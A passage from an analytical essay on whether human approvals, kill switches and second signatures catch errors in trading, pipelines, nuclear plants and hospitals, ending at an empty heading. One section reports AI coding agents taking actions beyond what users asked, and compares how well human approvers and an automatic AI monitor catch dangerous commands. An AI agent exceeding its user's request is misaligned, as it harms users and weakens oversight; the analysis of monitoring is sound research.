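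Drills help only if they include the part that people find difficult. Enbridge's operators did simulated exercises every year, and most of those the NTSB interviewed had experienced leaks mainly in these exercises. But they trained individually, with instructors playing the other staff, so they never practised disagreeing with a real analyst who was confident and wrong. Unlike the operators, the analysts and supervisors didn't have to requalify. The NTSB recommended that Enbridge train all three groups together twice a year, using the leak detection software, much as airlines train crews to question each other.

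RTS 6 doesn't require trading firms to publish how quickly staff used the kill function in their yearly tests. A good test would time each part of the response. Managers could start a runaway algorithm in a simulated market without telling the desk what was wrong, and record when someone noticed it, when someone decided to stop it and when the last order disappeared. The test should also cover what staff do with the position left after they use the kill function, since that is the most expensive part.

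Drills can themselves cause losses. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test using artificial data. On Monday morning one trading desk was still using that data to set its prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. The SEC criticised it for not asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Had Knight asked, it might have found the problem with the router that failed ten months later.

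### Fast faults, misread faults and rescues

People have also stepped in successfully. Citigroup's trader cancelled the mistaken basket after seeing a position that should have been impossible. In June 1985 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost its main supply of water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. An operator tried to start the backup supply but pressed the wrong two buttons and shut it off, and then valves and pumps failed as well. Staff went to the equipment, operated it by hand and restored the water in about 15 minutes, before the reactor core was damaged. They had little trouble diagnosing the problem because everyone knew the plant had lost the water it needed.

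| Kind of case | Examples | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast for any person | The last 15 seconds of the E-Mini's fall; Knight's first few seconds | An automatic limit or pause |
| Slow enough, but people misread the fault | Line 6B; the rest of Knight's 45 minutes | A fixed point at which to stop, and information from someone outside the team |
| Caught by a person | Citigroup's cancellation; Davis-Besse | A clear sign of what is wrong, and controls within reach |

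Knight appears twice because its accident, though the fastest in the table, became one that people could have cut short. An automatic limit on the account would have greatly reduced the losses during the later confusion.

The view that a trained person must be able to stop the system still holds, provided that the person can stop it before knowing the cause of the problem. Staff at Knight and Enbridge treated stopping as a decision to make after the diagnosis, and kept the system running, or restarted it, while they looked for the cause. A stop that brings the system to a safe state gives people time to diagnose the problem. Where stopping is itself dangerous, people need to understand more before they act, which makes training more important.

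Automatic limits have a better record than human operators of acting quickly. They could also help when staff misread a fault, if staff can't override them based on their own explanation of it. For example, a control system could block a pipeline from restarting after a major leak alarm until someone had inspected the pipeline. But the automatic pauses inside trading firms on 6 May 2010 led to a shortage of buyers, so designers have to consider what happens when many limits act together.

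Sceptics about sign-off can point to the approvals at Marshall. The on-call supervisor who agreed to the second restart relied on the same analyst as the people who asked for permission. The supervisor had the same explanation and no new facts, so the extra approval added nothing that could have changed the decision. The spill ended after a call from someone who had seen the oil but had no authority over the pipeline.

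## Whether people read what they approve

An approver can stop an error only by noticing something the person or program making the request has missed. If a request can be granted with one click on a screen, the approver may not look at it at all. The Citigroup sale of May 2022 shows how this happens. Two regulators reconstructed what the trader had on screen before each click.

### An order that looked right

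Traders on the desk could use a spreadsheet tool to work out which shares a basket should contain, but it was unavailable that morning. The trader typed the order straight into the order management system and put 58 million in the box for units instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

Because the price was missing, the one field the trader checked showed −58,000,000, and the quantity box beside it showed 58,000,000. Someone looking for 58 million would have seen that figure in both places, and the minus sign may have looked natural on a sale.

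Missing market data also spoiled the warning meant for this kind of mistake. The order triggered a soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million, but the message gave no amount. According to the FCA, it read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." Wave notional is the desk's term for a basket's total value. The PRA adds that the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to find this message.

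The figure the trader checked and the warning that should have contradicted it therefore failed together, as one faulty sensor can disable both an alarm and an automatic shutdown. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, so the software could evidently calculate it another way. A safer design would have used that total or refused to send a basket whose size it couldn't calculate.

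### 711 warnings and two clicks

The warning window had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose the override without scrolling. The whole list filled 40 screens of 18 lines and would have taken about 24 minutes to read at two seconds a line. Few traders would spend that long on warnings while a client's trade was still unhedged.

The trader could have discovered the error by reading and understanding just one of the warnings about order size. Most of the soft warnings were about single orders worth more than $50 million, or orders for more than 30 per cent of a stock's average daily trading. Neither should have been possible in the intended basket, which was worth $58 million and spread over 349 stocks, an average of about $166,000 per stock. The 18 visible lines very probably included some of these warnings.

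The design of the window made this less likely. It mixed 65 hard-block messages with 646 soft warnings, although a hard block meant that the system had refused to send part of the order. The system also checked each order separately, so it removed the 58 that broke a hard limit and let the other 291 continue, although having to block a sixth of the basket was good evidence that something was wrong with the whole basket.

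The trader then clicked "OK" in the "Final Trade Confirmation" window, and the number of warnings doesn't explain that click. The window contained a short table showing 291 remaining orders with a total value of about $196 billion, nearly 3,400 times what the trader meant to sell.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The London desk had no such block. A block there would have cancelled the whole order whether or not anyone read the warnings. Citigroup added the same limit in London 11 days after the incident. That limit is nearly 70 times the intended basket of $58 million, so an order mistakenly entered as $580 million would probably get past it, and stopping the error would still depend on a trader reading a warning.

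### Reconciling the figures

The regulators give several totals for what Citigroup blocked and what it sent on, because they measure at different points.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Removed by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Released by the trader's "OK" | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by the electronic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
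| Passed to the execution algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after they began trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The FCA says in its press summary that controls blocked $255 billion, which is the sum of the $248 billion and the $7 billion. The last two rows add up to $187.6 billion, $1.4 billion less than the algorithm received. That gap equals the value of the shares sold, though the match may be partly luck because the larger figures are rounded. There were 65 hard-block warnings for only 58 orders, presumably because some orders broke the limits on both value and number of shares.

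The PRA fined the firm £33.9 million, which brought the two fines to £61.6 million. Without the 30 per cent discounts for settling early, they would have come to £88.1 million.

### Alerts that nobody passed on

After the orders left the trader's screen, two teams could have caught the mistake. The desk covering for absent colleagues didn't escalate its 284 alerts, although the PRA found that its monitoring system clearly showed they all came from one desk and one trader. The staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market and didn't connect the fall with an order from their own firm. A senior manager told them about the connection after the trader had cancelled the order.

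The separate risk team saw too few alerts, because its system hid 226 of the 234 about orders suspended for sending too many messages. After the cancellation, the team emailed the covering desk, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The covering desk had missed an important alert before. In May 2018, an exchange rejected both halves of the firm's paired trade, a purchase and a sale of the same 3.5 million shares, for exceeding the exchange's size cap. Staff saw the alert about the purchase, split that order in two and got the first part into the closing auction. They didn't see the alert about the sale until the auction was over. The firm had bought 2 million shares with no sale to offset them, and lost $2.7 million. The monitoring system didn't rank alerts by size or urgency, so staff dealt with them one after another.

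In 2022 the trader found the error while checking the risk screen to make sure that a junior colleague had recorded the client's side of the trade. The screen showed a short position, which contradicted what the trader believed. Unlike the field that displayed −58,000,000, that position came from the trades themselves.

### Learning to click through

The same desk had a smaller incident in November 2020. A trader hedging a $12.5 million basket saw a pop-up message that some orders would go out with a price limit. The trader closed it and sent the orders, then noticed that they were taking unusually long to trade. A software update had applied the limit to the wrong kind of order. The loss was minor. The trader explained that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. This time the message accurately described the fault, but the trader had learned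 to expect it on ordinary orders.

Three months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate, in this system or another. They warned that mistaken orders might get through and disrupt the market. A firm that doesn't examine overrides can't tell whether its traders consider each warning or dismiss them all.

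*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to warnings as they are repeated, an effect psychologists call habituation. It also cites research showing that people may not understand a permission request even when it is on their screen. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, cite a finding that people click through more than 90 per cent of browser warnings about insecure connections without reading them. A click-through rate alone can't establish that people didn't read the warnings, because it also counts those who read a warning, recognised the website and decided to continue.

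The best remedy depends on why people click through a warning without reading it. A new colour or layout might help a trader who has stopped noticing the warning. But a trader who has learned that the warning is nearly always false can notice the new design and dismiss it just as quickly. A forced delay would give a hurried trader time to read. But if a trader gets 100 warnings a day and each one locks the button for five seconds, the delays add up to more than eight minutes a day, nearly all of it spent on harmless orders while prices move. People may also get used to a new design or use the delay to look at another screen. A useful trial would have to last for weeks and count the errors caught, since people can look at a warning for longer without understanding it any better.

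### Making the trader type something

ESMA recommends requiring traders to do more than click to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details or revising the fields that define it. ESMA based its guidance on supervisory experience, discussions with national regulators and a review of firms' controls, and it cites no experiment in which requiring more than a click caught more errors. The FCA also believes that well-designed pop-ups make traders pause and reflect, but its evidence is a case in which a badly designed pop-up failed to make a trader do so.

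The idea is plausible because it is harder to type than to click without thinking. But some of the Berlin students accepted a wrong diagnosis even after opening every necessary reading, which is a reason for caution.

Whether a confirmation step catches an error depends largely on what the trader has to type. Entering the Citigroup order again would probably have reproduced the mistake, because the trader believed that 58 million was correct and could have put it in the same wrong box. The system could instead have required the trader to enter the intended total in dollars, then compared it with its own calculation. The trader would have typed 58 million, the software would have calculated $444 billion, and the mismatch would have stopped the order. This check works even if the trader pays no attention to the warning, because the software makes the comparison.

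A typed confirmation would also have to cover the whole basket at once. Nobody could type a considered answer to 646 separate warnings, and a trader who had to try would soon paste the same text into each one. Even a single question will become routine if ordinary orders trigger it all day, so the threshold for triggering it matters as much as requiring a typed answer.

### Programs that ask permission for each action

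The most direct recent evidence on approval comes from AI agents that write software. Anthropic's Claude Code writes code on a developer's computer and can run commands there, such as deleting files or sending data to a server. By default, it used to ask the developer before running a command or changing a file. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in use in April 2026 and found that 15 asked people to approve actions as they arose. They point out that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can lead to dozens of approval prompts.

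According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's newer post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 per cent. Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Plant staff do much the same when they bypass a trip that keeps shutting down a healthy process.

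The newer post also describes an experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

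Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic check, an AI model that judges each action before the agent takes it. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Its published totals are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

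The testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the automatic check caught, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. If the testers and the check had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the check, but they caught only six. Some commands were apparently hard for both to catch. A company that put a person behind such a check would then gain less than the person's own catch rate suggests. The same problem leads plant engineers to insist on separate safeguards.

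Anthropic published these figures about its own product to explain why it was making the automatic check the default for most subscribers. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer might be more careful with a command that could delete a year's work. However, people also tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who reached it late may have differed in other ways from those who reached it early, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

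Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own setting and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the sessions.

Two other findings suggest that people pay more attention when they consider the work as a whole. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for the whole task, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans. This suggests that they read the plans, but it is weak evidence that they can spot danger, since they may reject a plan simply because they want something else. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often.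 Some of them may have stopped approving each step so that they could watch the work as a whole. The study adds that little is known about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully are as careful about the actions it asks to take.

A developer can often restore an earlier version of a file, but a trader can't take back a completed sale and an operator can't undo a release of gas. A developer may also get 50 prompts in an afternoon, while the person who authorises bypasses of a plant's trips may get only a few requests a week and have time to visit the equipment. The catch rates from Anthropic's coding experiment therefore shouldn't be applied to that person. They are more relevant to a trading desk where pop-ups appear all day, nearly all of them are harmless and one click dismisses them.

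### Why an approval rate proves little

Reviewers may be reading the prompts even if they approve 93 or 97 per cent of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful reviewer should approve those.

Suppose 1,000 requests include five harmful ones. A reviewer who rejects 7 per cent at random rejects 70 requests, including 0.35 harmful ones on average, and has about a 70 per cent chance of missing all five. A reviewer who reads every request might reject only the five harmful ones.

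| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 995 |
| Rejects 7% at random | 93% | 0.35 of 5 on average | About 70 of 995 |
| Reads carefully | 99.5% | 5 of 5 | 0 of 995 |
| Reads carefully but is overcautious | 93% | 5 of 5 | 65 of 995 |

The careful reader has a higher approval rate than the one who rejects at random, and two reviewers with identical rates catch very different numbers of harmful requests. The reason is that harmful requests are too rare to affect the average. If H is the share of harmful requests that a reviewer catches and F is the share of harmless ones that he or she refuses, then in this example

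approval rate = 1 − 0.005H − 0.995F.

A reviewer who catches every harmful request has an approval rate only half a percentage point lower than one who catches none. Nearly all the remaining variation in approval rates comes from how often reviewers refuse harmless requests.

A company therefore has to measure both H, the share of harmful requests a reviewer refuses, and F, the share of harmless ones, since someone who refuses everything also catches every harmful request. If H and F are equal, the reviewer can't tell the two kinds of request apart. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts its testers refused. If it was 3 per cent, the share of all prompts that ordinary users refuse, the testers were more than four times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as a harmless one, which is poor but better than clicking at random. After 50 prompts, they refused the dangerous command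 only 5 per cent of the time, which on the same assumption is barely better than chance.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, a fast automatic check refused 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of a set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding a slower second check of everything the first had flagged cut the needless refusals to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 actions. Anthropic wrote that switching to the automatic check would arguably be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

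A company can't calculate H from its ordinary records, because a harmful request that was approved may look like any other approval until something goes wrong. It has to plant requests it knows are harmful and make sure they can't take effect. It would also need a fair number of them, because even if an approver caught 14 out of 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 22 per cent. The tests should arrive late in busy shifts as well as early in quiet ones, since a short trial with fresh reviewers would miss the decline that Anthropic saw.

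### What approval can add to watching and limits

The trader who carelessly approved the Citigroup order twice also stopped it, so the case gives more support to keeping a trained person in charge than the two approvals alone suggest. The trader had different information when stopping the order, because the risk screen showed what it was doing, while the warning windows were prompts for permission to continue. Trained people may therefore be more useful watching results, or judging a whole plan, than approving each step of it. But the trader stopped the order too late to prevent $1.4 billion of sales, so watching results can't replace checking an order before it is sent.

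The evidence more clearly supports the view that limits must act without a person. The FCA treated the lack of a limit on basket size as the central failing, and such a limit works without anyone reading anything. Anthropic's automatic check also did far better than its testers. Unlike a fixed $4 billion limit on basket size, though, that check relies on a trained model, and nobody can list in advance which commands the model will misjudge.

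Sceptics of sign-off are right about frequent, one-click approvals. Citigroup's trader accepted the warnings and then the final total, so a record of the approvals would have looked complete. But the trader and the testers were all in the middle of other work, which they couldn't finish until they answered the prompt. Someone with few requests to review, enough time and no stake in approving them might do much better.

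## Whether a second signature catches errors

A colleague who reviews finished work usually has more time than a trader clicking through warnings, and can send the work back. But the review helps only if the reviewer can notice something the first person missed.

### What the second person signs

A permit to work is a form that lets named people do a particular job on particular equipment for a limited time. The person in charge of the area signs to confirm that the equipment is safe to work on, for example because staff have closed and locked the valves around it. The worker signs to accept the conditions, and both sign again when the job ends.

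Management of change is the review a plant does before altering its equipment, materials or procedures. Someone describes the change, others assess how it could affect safety, and a manager authorises it. In June 1974 a chemical works at Flixborough in England exploded and killed 28 people, after staff installed a temporary bypass pipe without a proper engineering check of its design.

In independent verification, a second person separately confirms that a valve or switch is in the right position. American nuclear plants had to adopt procedures for this after Three Mile Island, where a closed valve had blocked the backup water. Banks similarly have one employee enter a payment or trade and another release it. Developers of a new or changed trading algorithm submit a description and test results, and staff from several departments approve the release.

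These reviewers have very different evidence to check against. A verifier can go and look at the valve, but someone releasing a payment may see only the screen a colleague filled in, and a compliance officer may have only the developer's account of what an algorithm does.

### Why two checks are not twice as safe

Suppose a worker makes a mistake in 1 job out of 100 and a checker misses 1 mistake in 10. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the worker's mistakes, the share of jobs with an unnoticed mistake is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is a tenth of what it would be without the check.

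Usually the two are connected, because whatever misled the worker can mislead the checker as well. Nuclear engineers call this dependence. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, gave it a chapter of its own. Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that one formula covers all five:

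chance that the checker misses the mistake = d + (1 − d) × k.

Here k is the miss rate of an independent checker, and d is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. At high dependence, d is one half, so the formula becomes (1 + k) ÷ 2. The table applies the formula to the example, where k is 0.1.

| Dependence | d | Mistakes the checker misses | Unnoticed mistakes per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1 |
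| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 1.45 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 23% | 2.3 |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 5.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10 |

At high dependence, the check reduces unnoticed mistakes by slightly less than half, from 10 to 5.5 per 1,000 jobs. That benefit would disappear if the worker relied on the checker and became less careful, so that the worker's own error rate rose from 1 per cent to about 1.8 per cent.

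Each additional signature adds less protection than the one before. Under SPAR-H, a simpler method used by the US nuclear regulator, analysts assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker and at least high dependence for a third, unless they can justify less. At those minimum levels, about 1 job in 8,000 would go wrong unnoticed with three checkers, compared with 1 in 100,000 if their misses were independent.

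The size of k depends on what the checker does. The 1983 edition of the handbook gives these estimates:

| Kind of check | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a written list | 1 in 10 |
| Routine check without a list | 1 in 5 |
| One-off check by someone with a reason to be alert | 1 in 20 |
| Check that involves a task of its own, such as a measurement | 1 in 100 |
| Check by the other member of a two-person team | 1 in 2 |

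None of these numbers should be treated as precise. Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for its values of d and recommended revising them when data became available. Engineers have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

### What makes a checker repeat a mistake

Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, attribute dependence between people's actions mostly to a shared wrong belief about the situation. They distinguish slips from mistakes of understanding. An operator who knows which valve to close but turns the wrong one has made a slip, which doesn't make the next error more likely. An operator who has misdiagnosed the fault will probably keep doing the wrong thing, and so will a colleague who accepts the diagnosis.

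Several common working arrangements lead people to share a wrong belief. If the worker and the checker read the same screen, a wrong figure misleads both. If they know and trust each other and the checker doesn't use a form, Whaley and Kelly think they are unlikely to judge independently. A checker who stands beside the worker and hears each step explained tends to see what the explanation suggests. When several people must sign, each can assume that someone else has read carefully.

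New information can make a later decision independent of an earlier one, but only if it changes someone's mind. In Whaley and Kelly's example, a relief valve sticks open at a nuclear plant that is shut down, and cooling water drains away. Operators might at first disbelieve the instruments showing the water level falling, but once the water was low enough, the pumps would begin to fail and set off alarms. Whaley and Kelly judge this signal strong enough to treat the operators' next decision as independent of their earlier one. A different crew or a long delay doesn't guarantee independence, because an organisation's staff can hold the same wrong belief on every shift. At Marshall, Enbridge's staff got fresh leak alarms on two shifts and still explained them away.

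Whaley and Kelly draw on research into memory and decision-making, but they present much of their guidance as new and untested. Yang and Park have begun to test the numbers, using records of student operators who raised the power of a simulated nuclear plant. They calculated how often a failure at one step was accompanied by a failure at a later one. Their estimates of d ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent, which suggests that five fixed levels describe real work poorly.

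The estimates are uncertain because each comes from no more than 16 trials, and both of the 100 per cent figures are based on one or two students who failed at both steps. Yang and Park also assumed that without dependence a student would fail only 1 time in 1,000, although students failed at the earlier steps in 6 to 33 per cent of trials. For one pair of steps they put d at 53 per cent, but it would have been about 30 per cent if they had used the students' actual failure rate at the later step, 33 per cent. The true value is probably between the two, since the actual rate already includes some effect of dependence. The experiment also measured successive steps in a procedure, and a checker reviewing someone else's work may behave differently.

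### Double-checking in hospitals

Plants record millions of verified valve positions, but there are few published counts of how many wrong positions the verifier found or missed. Hospitals have measured a similar task much better. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, particularly if the drug is dangerous or the patient is a child.

Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies, ten observational and three randomised, in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*. They rated only three of the 13 as good. Of those good studies, one found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient to tell whether double-checking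 works.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) then ran a much larger study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Observers on nine wards of a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses and recorded how they checked each one. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked a dose compared it with the patient's records to find errors.

The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses did one for more than 93 per cent of them. But only 36 checks, or 1 per cent, were independent. In nearly all the rest, one nurse told the other something that could influence the result, such as the dose before the other had worked it out. Westbrook and colleagues call these checks "primed".

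Where the hospital required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with one than without, a difference that could be due to chance. The plausible range ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The hospital's policy was meant to produce independent checks, but the study included only 36 of them, too few to test whether they reduce errors.

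Nurses could choose whether to double-check the remaining 1,577 doses, and did so for about a quarter of them. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for the double-checked doses, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps nurses who ask for help because they are unsure get a more attentive check than those who follow a rule. But careful nurses may ask for more checks and make fewer errors anyway. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours of work for every 1,000 doses checked.

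A randomised trial in a simulated hospital gives more support to using a second checker. Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, planted two errors in a case that 43 pairs of nurses worked through. All the nurses assigned to double-check noticed that a vial contained the wrong drug, compared with 54 per cent of those who checked alone. Only 33 per cent of the double-checkers noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 9 per cent of the single checkers, and this difference could be due to chance. Nurses could spot the wrong vial by reading its label, but they had to redo the calculation to find the wrong dose.

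The hospital results probably apply best to routine work that two colleagues do side by side, such as checking a row of valves or releasing ordinary payments. They apply less to an engineer who spends two days reviewing a new pipe. The most widely applicable finding is that staff can sign for nearly every second check while almost never doing one independently, so an auditor who counted signatures on those wards would have found excellent compliance.

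### The permit at Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform run by the American company Occidental, had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. On 6 July 1988, the day shift had shut down pump A for maintenance that hadn't yet begun. Under a separate permit, contractors had removed the pump's pressure relief valve to test it. They couldn't put it back before the shift ended, so they covered the open pipe with a metal plate and suspended their permit until the next day.

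At about 9:45 p.m. pump B stopped and wouldn't restart. The night shift knew about the planned maintenance on pump A and believed they could safely bring it back into use, but they didn't know that its relief valve was missing. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded in 1990 that condensate had probably leaked around the plate when the workers tried to start pump A. The first explosion came at about 10 p.m., and 167 people died.

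The valve job had a permit with signatures on it, but the permit didn't help because the night shift had no reliable way of finding out about it. The permits for the pump and the valve didn't refer to each other, staff stored suspended permits away from the control room, and nobody mentioned the missing valve at the shift handover. Ten months earlier, a rigger had died on the platform in an accident that also exposed weaknesses in permits and handovers.

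A permit records that equipment was safe for a particular job when someone signed. At Piper Alpha, the night shift needed to know several hours later whether the pump was safe to start. An additional signature on the valve permit would have changed nothing. A lock on the pump's isolation valves, with the key attached to the permit, could have stopped anyone from using the pump without finding out about the valve work. Cullen recommended that permit systems include such locks.

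### Three people and a $900 million payment

On 11 August 2020 Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pay lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan.

Citibank's procedure required three people. A contractor in India entered the payment, a second contractor there checked it, and a senior manager in the United States approved it. The loan software required staff to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the loan, and then redirect the principal to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank. Redirecting it meant filling in three fields, but they filled in only one, which all three people believed was enough.

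In Whaley and Kelly's terms, this was a mistake of understanding, which reviewers are likely to repeat. If the two reviewers had each missed 1 error in 10 independently, together they would have missed 1 in 100. But they shared the first contractor's belief about the software, so their errors were almost completely dependent and the two extra approvals gave almost no protection. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but it didn't state the amount, and the staff expected some to leave because they were paying interest.

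Staff discovered the error the next day when they reviewed the bank's accounts. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. A court ruled in their favour in February 2021, but an appeals court reversed the decision in September 2022.

The reviewers could have caught the mistake if the final screen had compared the total received from Revlon with the total about to be paid out. Software could also make that comparison and hold any payment that exceeded what the borrower had sent.

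### Limits changed without approval

A second signature can also fail because nobody asks for it. Citigroup's London broker had a system that automatically quoted clients prices for equity derivatives, with a cap on the size of each quote. Changing the cap required approval from an internal risk and compliance council. The PRA found that between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed the cap about 985 times without that approval, not knowing they needed it. Only 31 of the changes raised the cap.

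The PRA doesn't attribute a loss to these changes. But the approval rule was unrealistic, because there were 985 changes in 14 months, or more than three every working day. A council that had to review all of them would soon have approved them by habit. If the rule had covered only increases, the council would have had about two requests a month and could have considered each one properly. The software could have enforced this by letting traders lower the cap but not raise it.

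In January 2021 the same broker's business staff asked its technology team to switch off some checks that another system already performed. Because of a software bug, the change also disabled controls on duplicate orders, volume and price. In May the system began repeating a client's order about 600 times a second and generated more than a million orders before staff cancelled it. The monitoring teams received no alert because the control that should have raised one was off. Anyone reviewing the request would have seen a sensible proposal to remove duplicate checks. Finding the fault required testing the remaining controls after the change.

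In the broker's annual review of its limits, the owner of each control had to justify its value, and a separate risk team was then supposed to challenge the owner. In 2022 outside reviewers found that the previous year's review had missed a limit on open orders that staff had documented incorrectly. There was not always evidence that the risk team had challenged the owners. Internal auditors had also found in 2020 that one approved limit change was still waiting for the technology team six months after staff had requested it.

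### Nine signatures on the wrong statement

In March 2012, about five months before Knight Capital's trading failure, its chief executive signed the yearly certificate that the American market access rule requires. According to the SEC, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The chief executive didn't notice the error, and eight senior employees had signed a supporting report that contained a similar one.

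The certificate's wording was an accident, and correcting it wouldn't have fixed the router. The reviews behind the certificate were the larger problem. In its first assessment, Knight mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some of the later reviews required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. A senior member of each business unit approved this work, and a compliance analyst was supposed to review it twice a year. Each signature depended on the work below it, so adding reviewers couldn't make up for the failure to consider a malfunction.

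The SEC also criticised Knight because no second technician had reviewed the installation that left one of the router's eight servers without the new code. It concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have prevented the disaster. This kind of review is more promising than the certificate because a second technician could have compared all eight servers, and a program could make the same comparison in seconds.

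### What reviewers of algorithms can see

Approving an algorithm is harder than comparing servers. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* uses interviews conducted in 2021 with 19 people, including managers, compliance officers, regulators and technical specialists. One compliance officer said that most colleagues had no background in algorithmic trading and would go by what the programmer told them. Another interviewee had worked on algorithmic compliance for much of his career but couldn't read code. A reviewer in that position has no more information than the developer, which is close to meeting the definition of high dependence.

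Several interviewees described demanding reviews of an algorithm's strategy and its likely effect on the market. None could recall an incident caused by a failure of the controls applied before release. This may mean the controls worked, or that firms seldom trace a problem back to the approval. The interviewees came from the researcher's own professional network, and people may be reluctant to discuss their firms' failures.

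The FCA's 2025 review of ten trading firms drew on their latest self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents, followed by a data request and meetings. Most firms had documented procedures for releasing algorithms and a consistent definition of a material change. At some, compliance staff questioned developers closely about how an algorithm would behave. Others had outdated policies, hadn't clearly defined a material change, or gave their boards no information about releases. Some firms looked back for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial. This was one of the few practices in the review that could reveal how often approval fails.

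The FCA published no figures for how many algorithms reviewers rejected or altered, how many faults they found, or how many faults emerged after approval, so readers can learn which firms had orderly procedures but not whether those procedures caught errors. The regulator followed up partly through attestations, which are signed statements by a firm confirming that it has done something. It used them with two firms and had made no further data requests by September 2025, according to *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request.

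### A model that changes a little at a time

Even a careful reviewer can miss a change made through small adjustments, and approving each one separately does not prevent the gradual build-up that ESMA warned of. Firms must approve and record each material change, so someone has to decide whether a given retraining is material.

A firm might retrain a model every week and treat any change of more than 10 per cent in its average order size as material. If each retraining raises the average by 1 per cent, no single change comes near the threshold, but after a year the orders are 68 per cent larger than those the firm originally tested. A manager who signed off all 52 versions would have compared each one with the version before it and found almost no difference.

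Firms can fix this by comparing each version with the last one they fully tested. The same model would then cross the threshold in the tenth week. Average order size is also too crude a measure on its own, because a retrained model can behave normally on quiet days and differently in a crisis. A better test would run the old and new versions on the same past trading days, including some very bad ones, and compare their orders. The FCA found that some firms already run simulations frequently instead of only before a release. A computer can do the comparison every week, so people only have to judge the few versions that differ.

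### Evidence that review prevents harm

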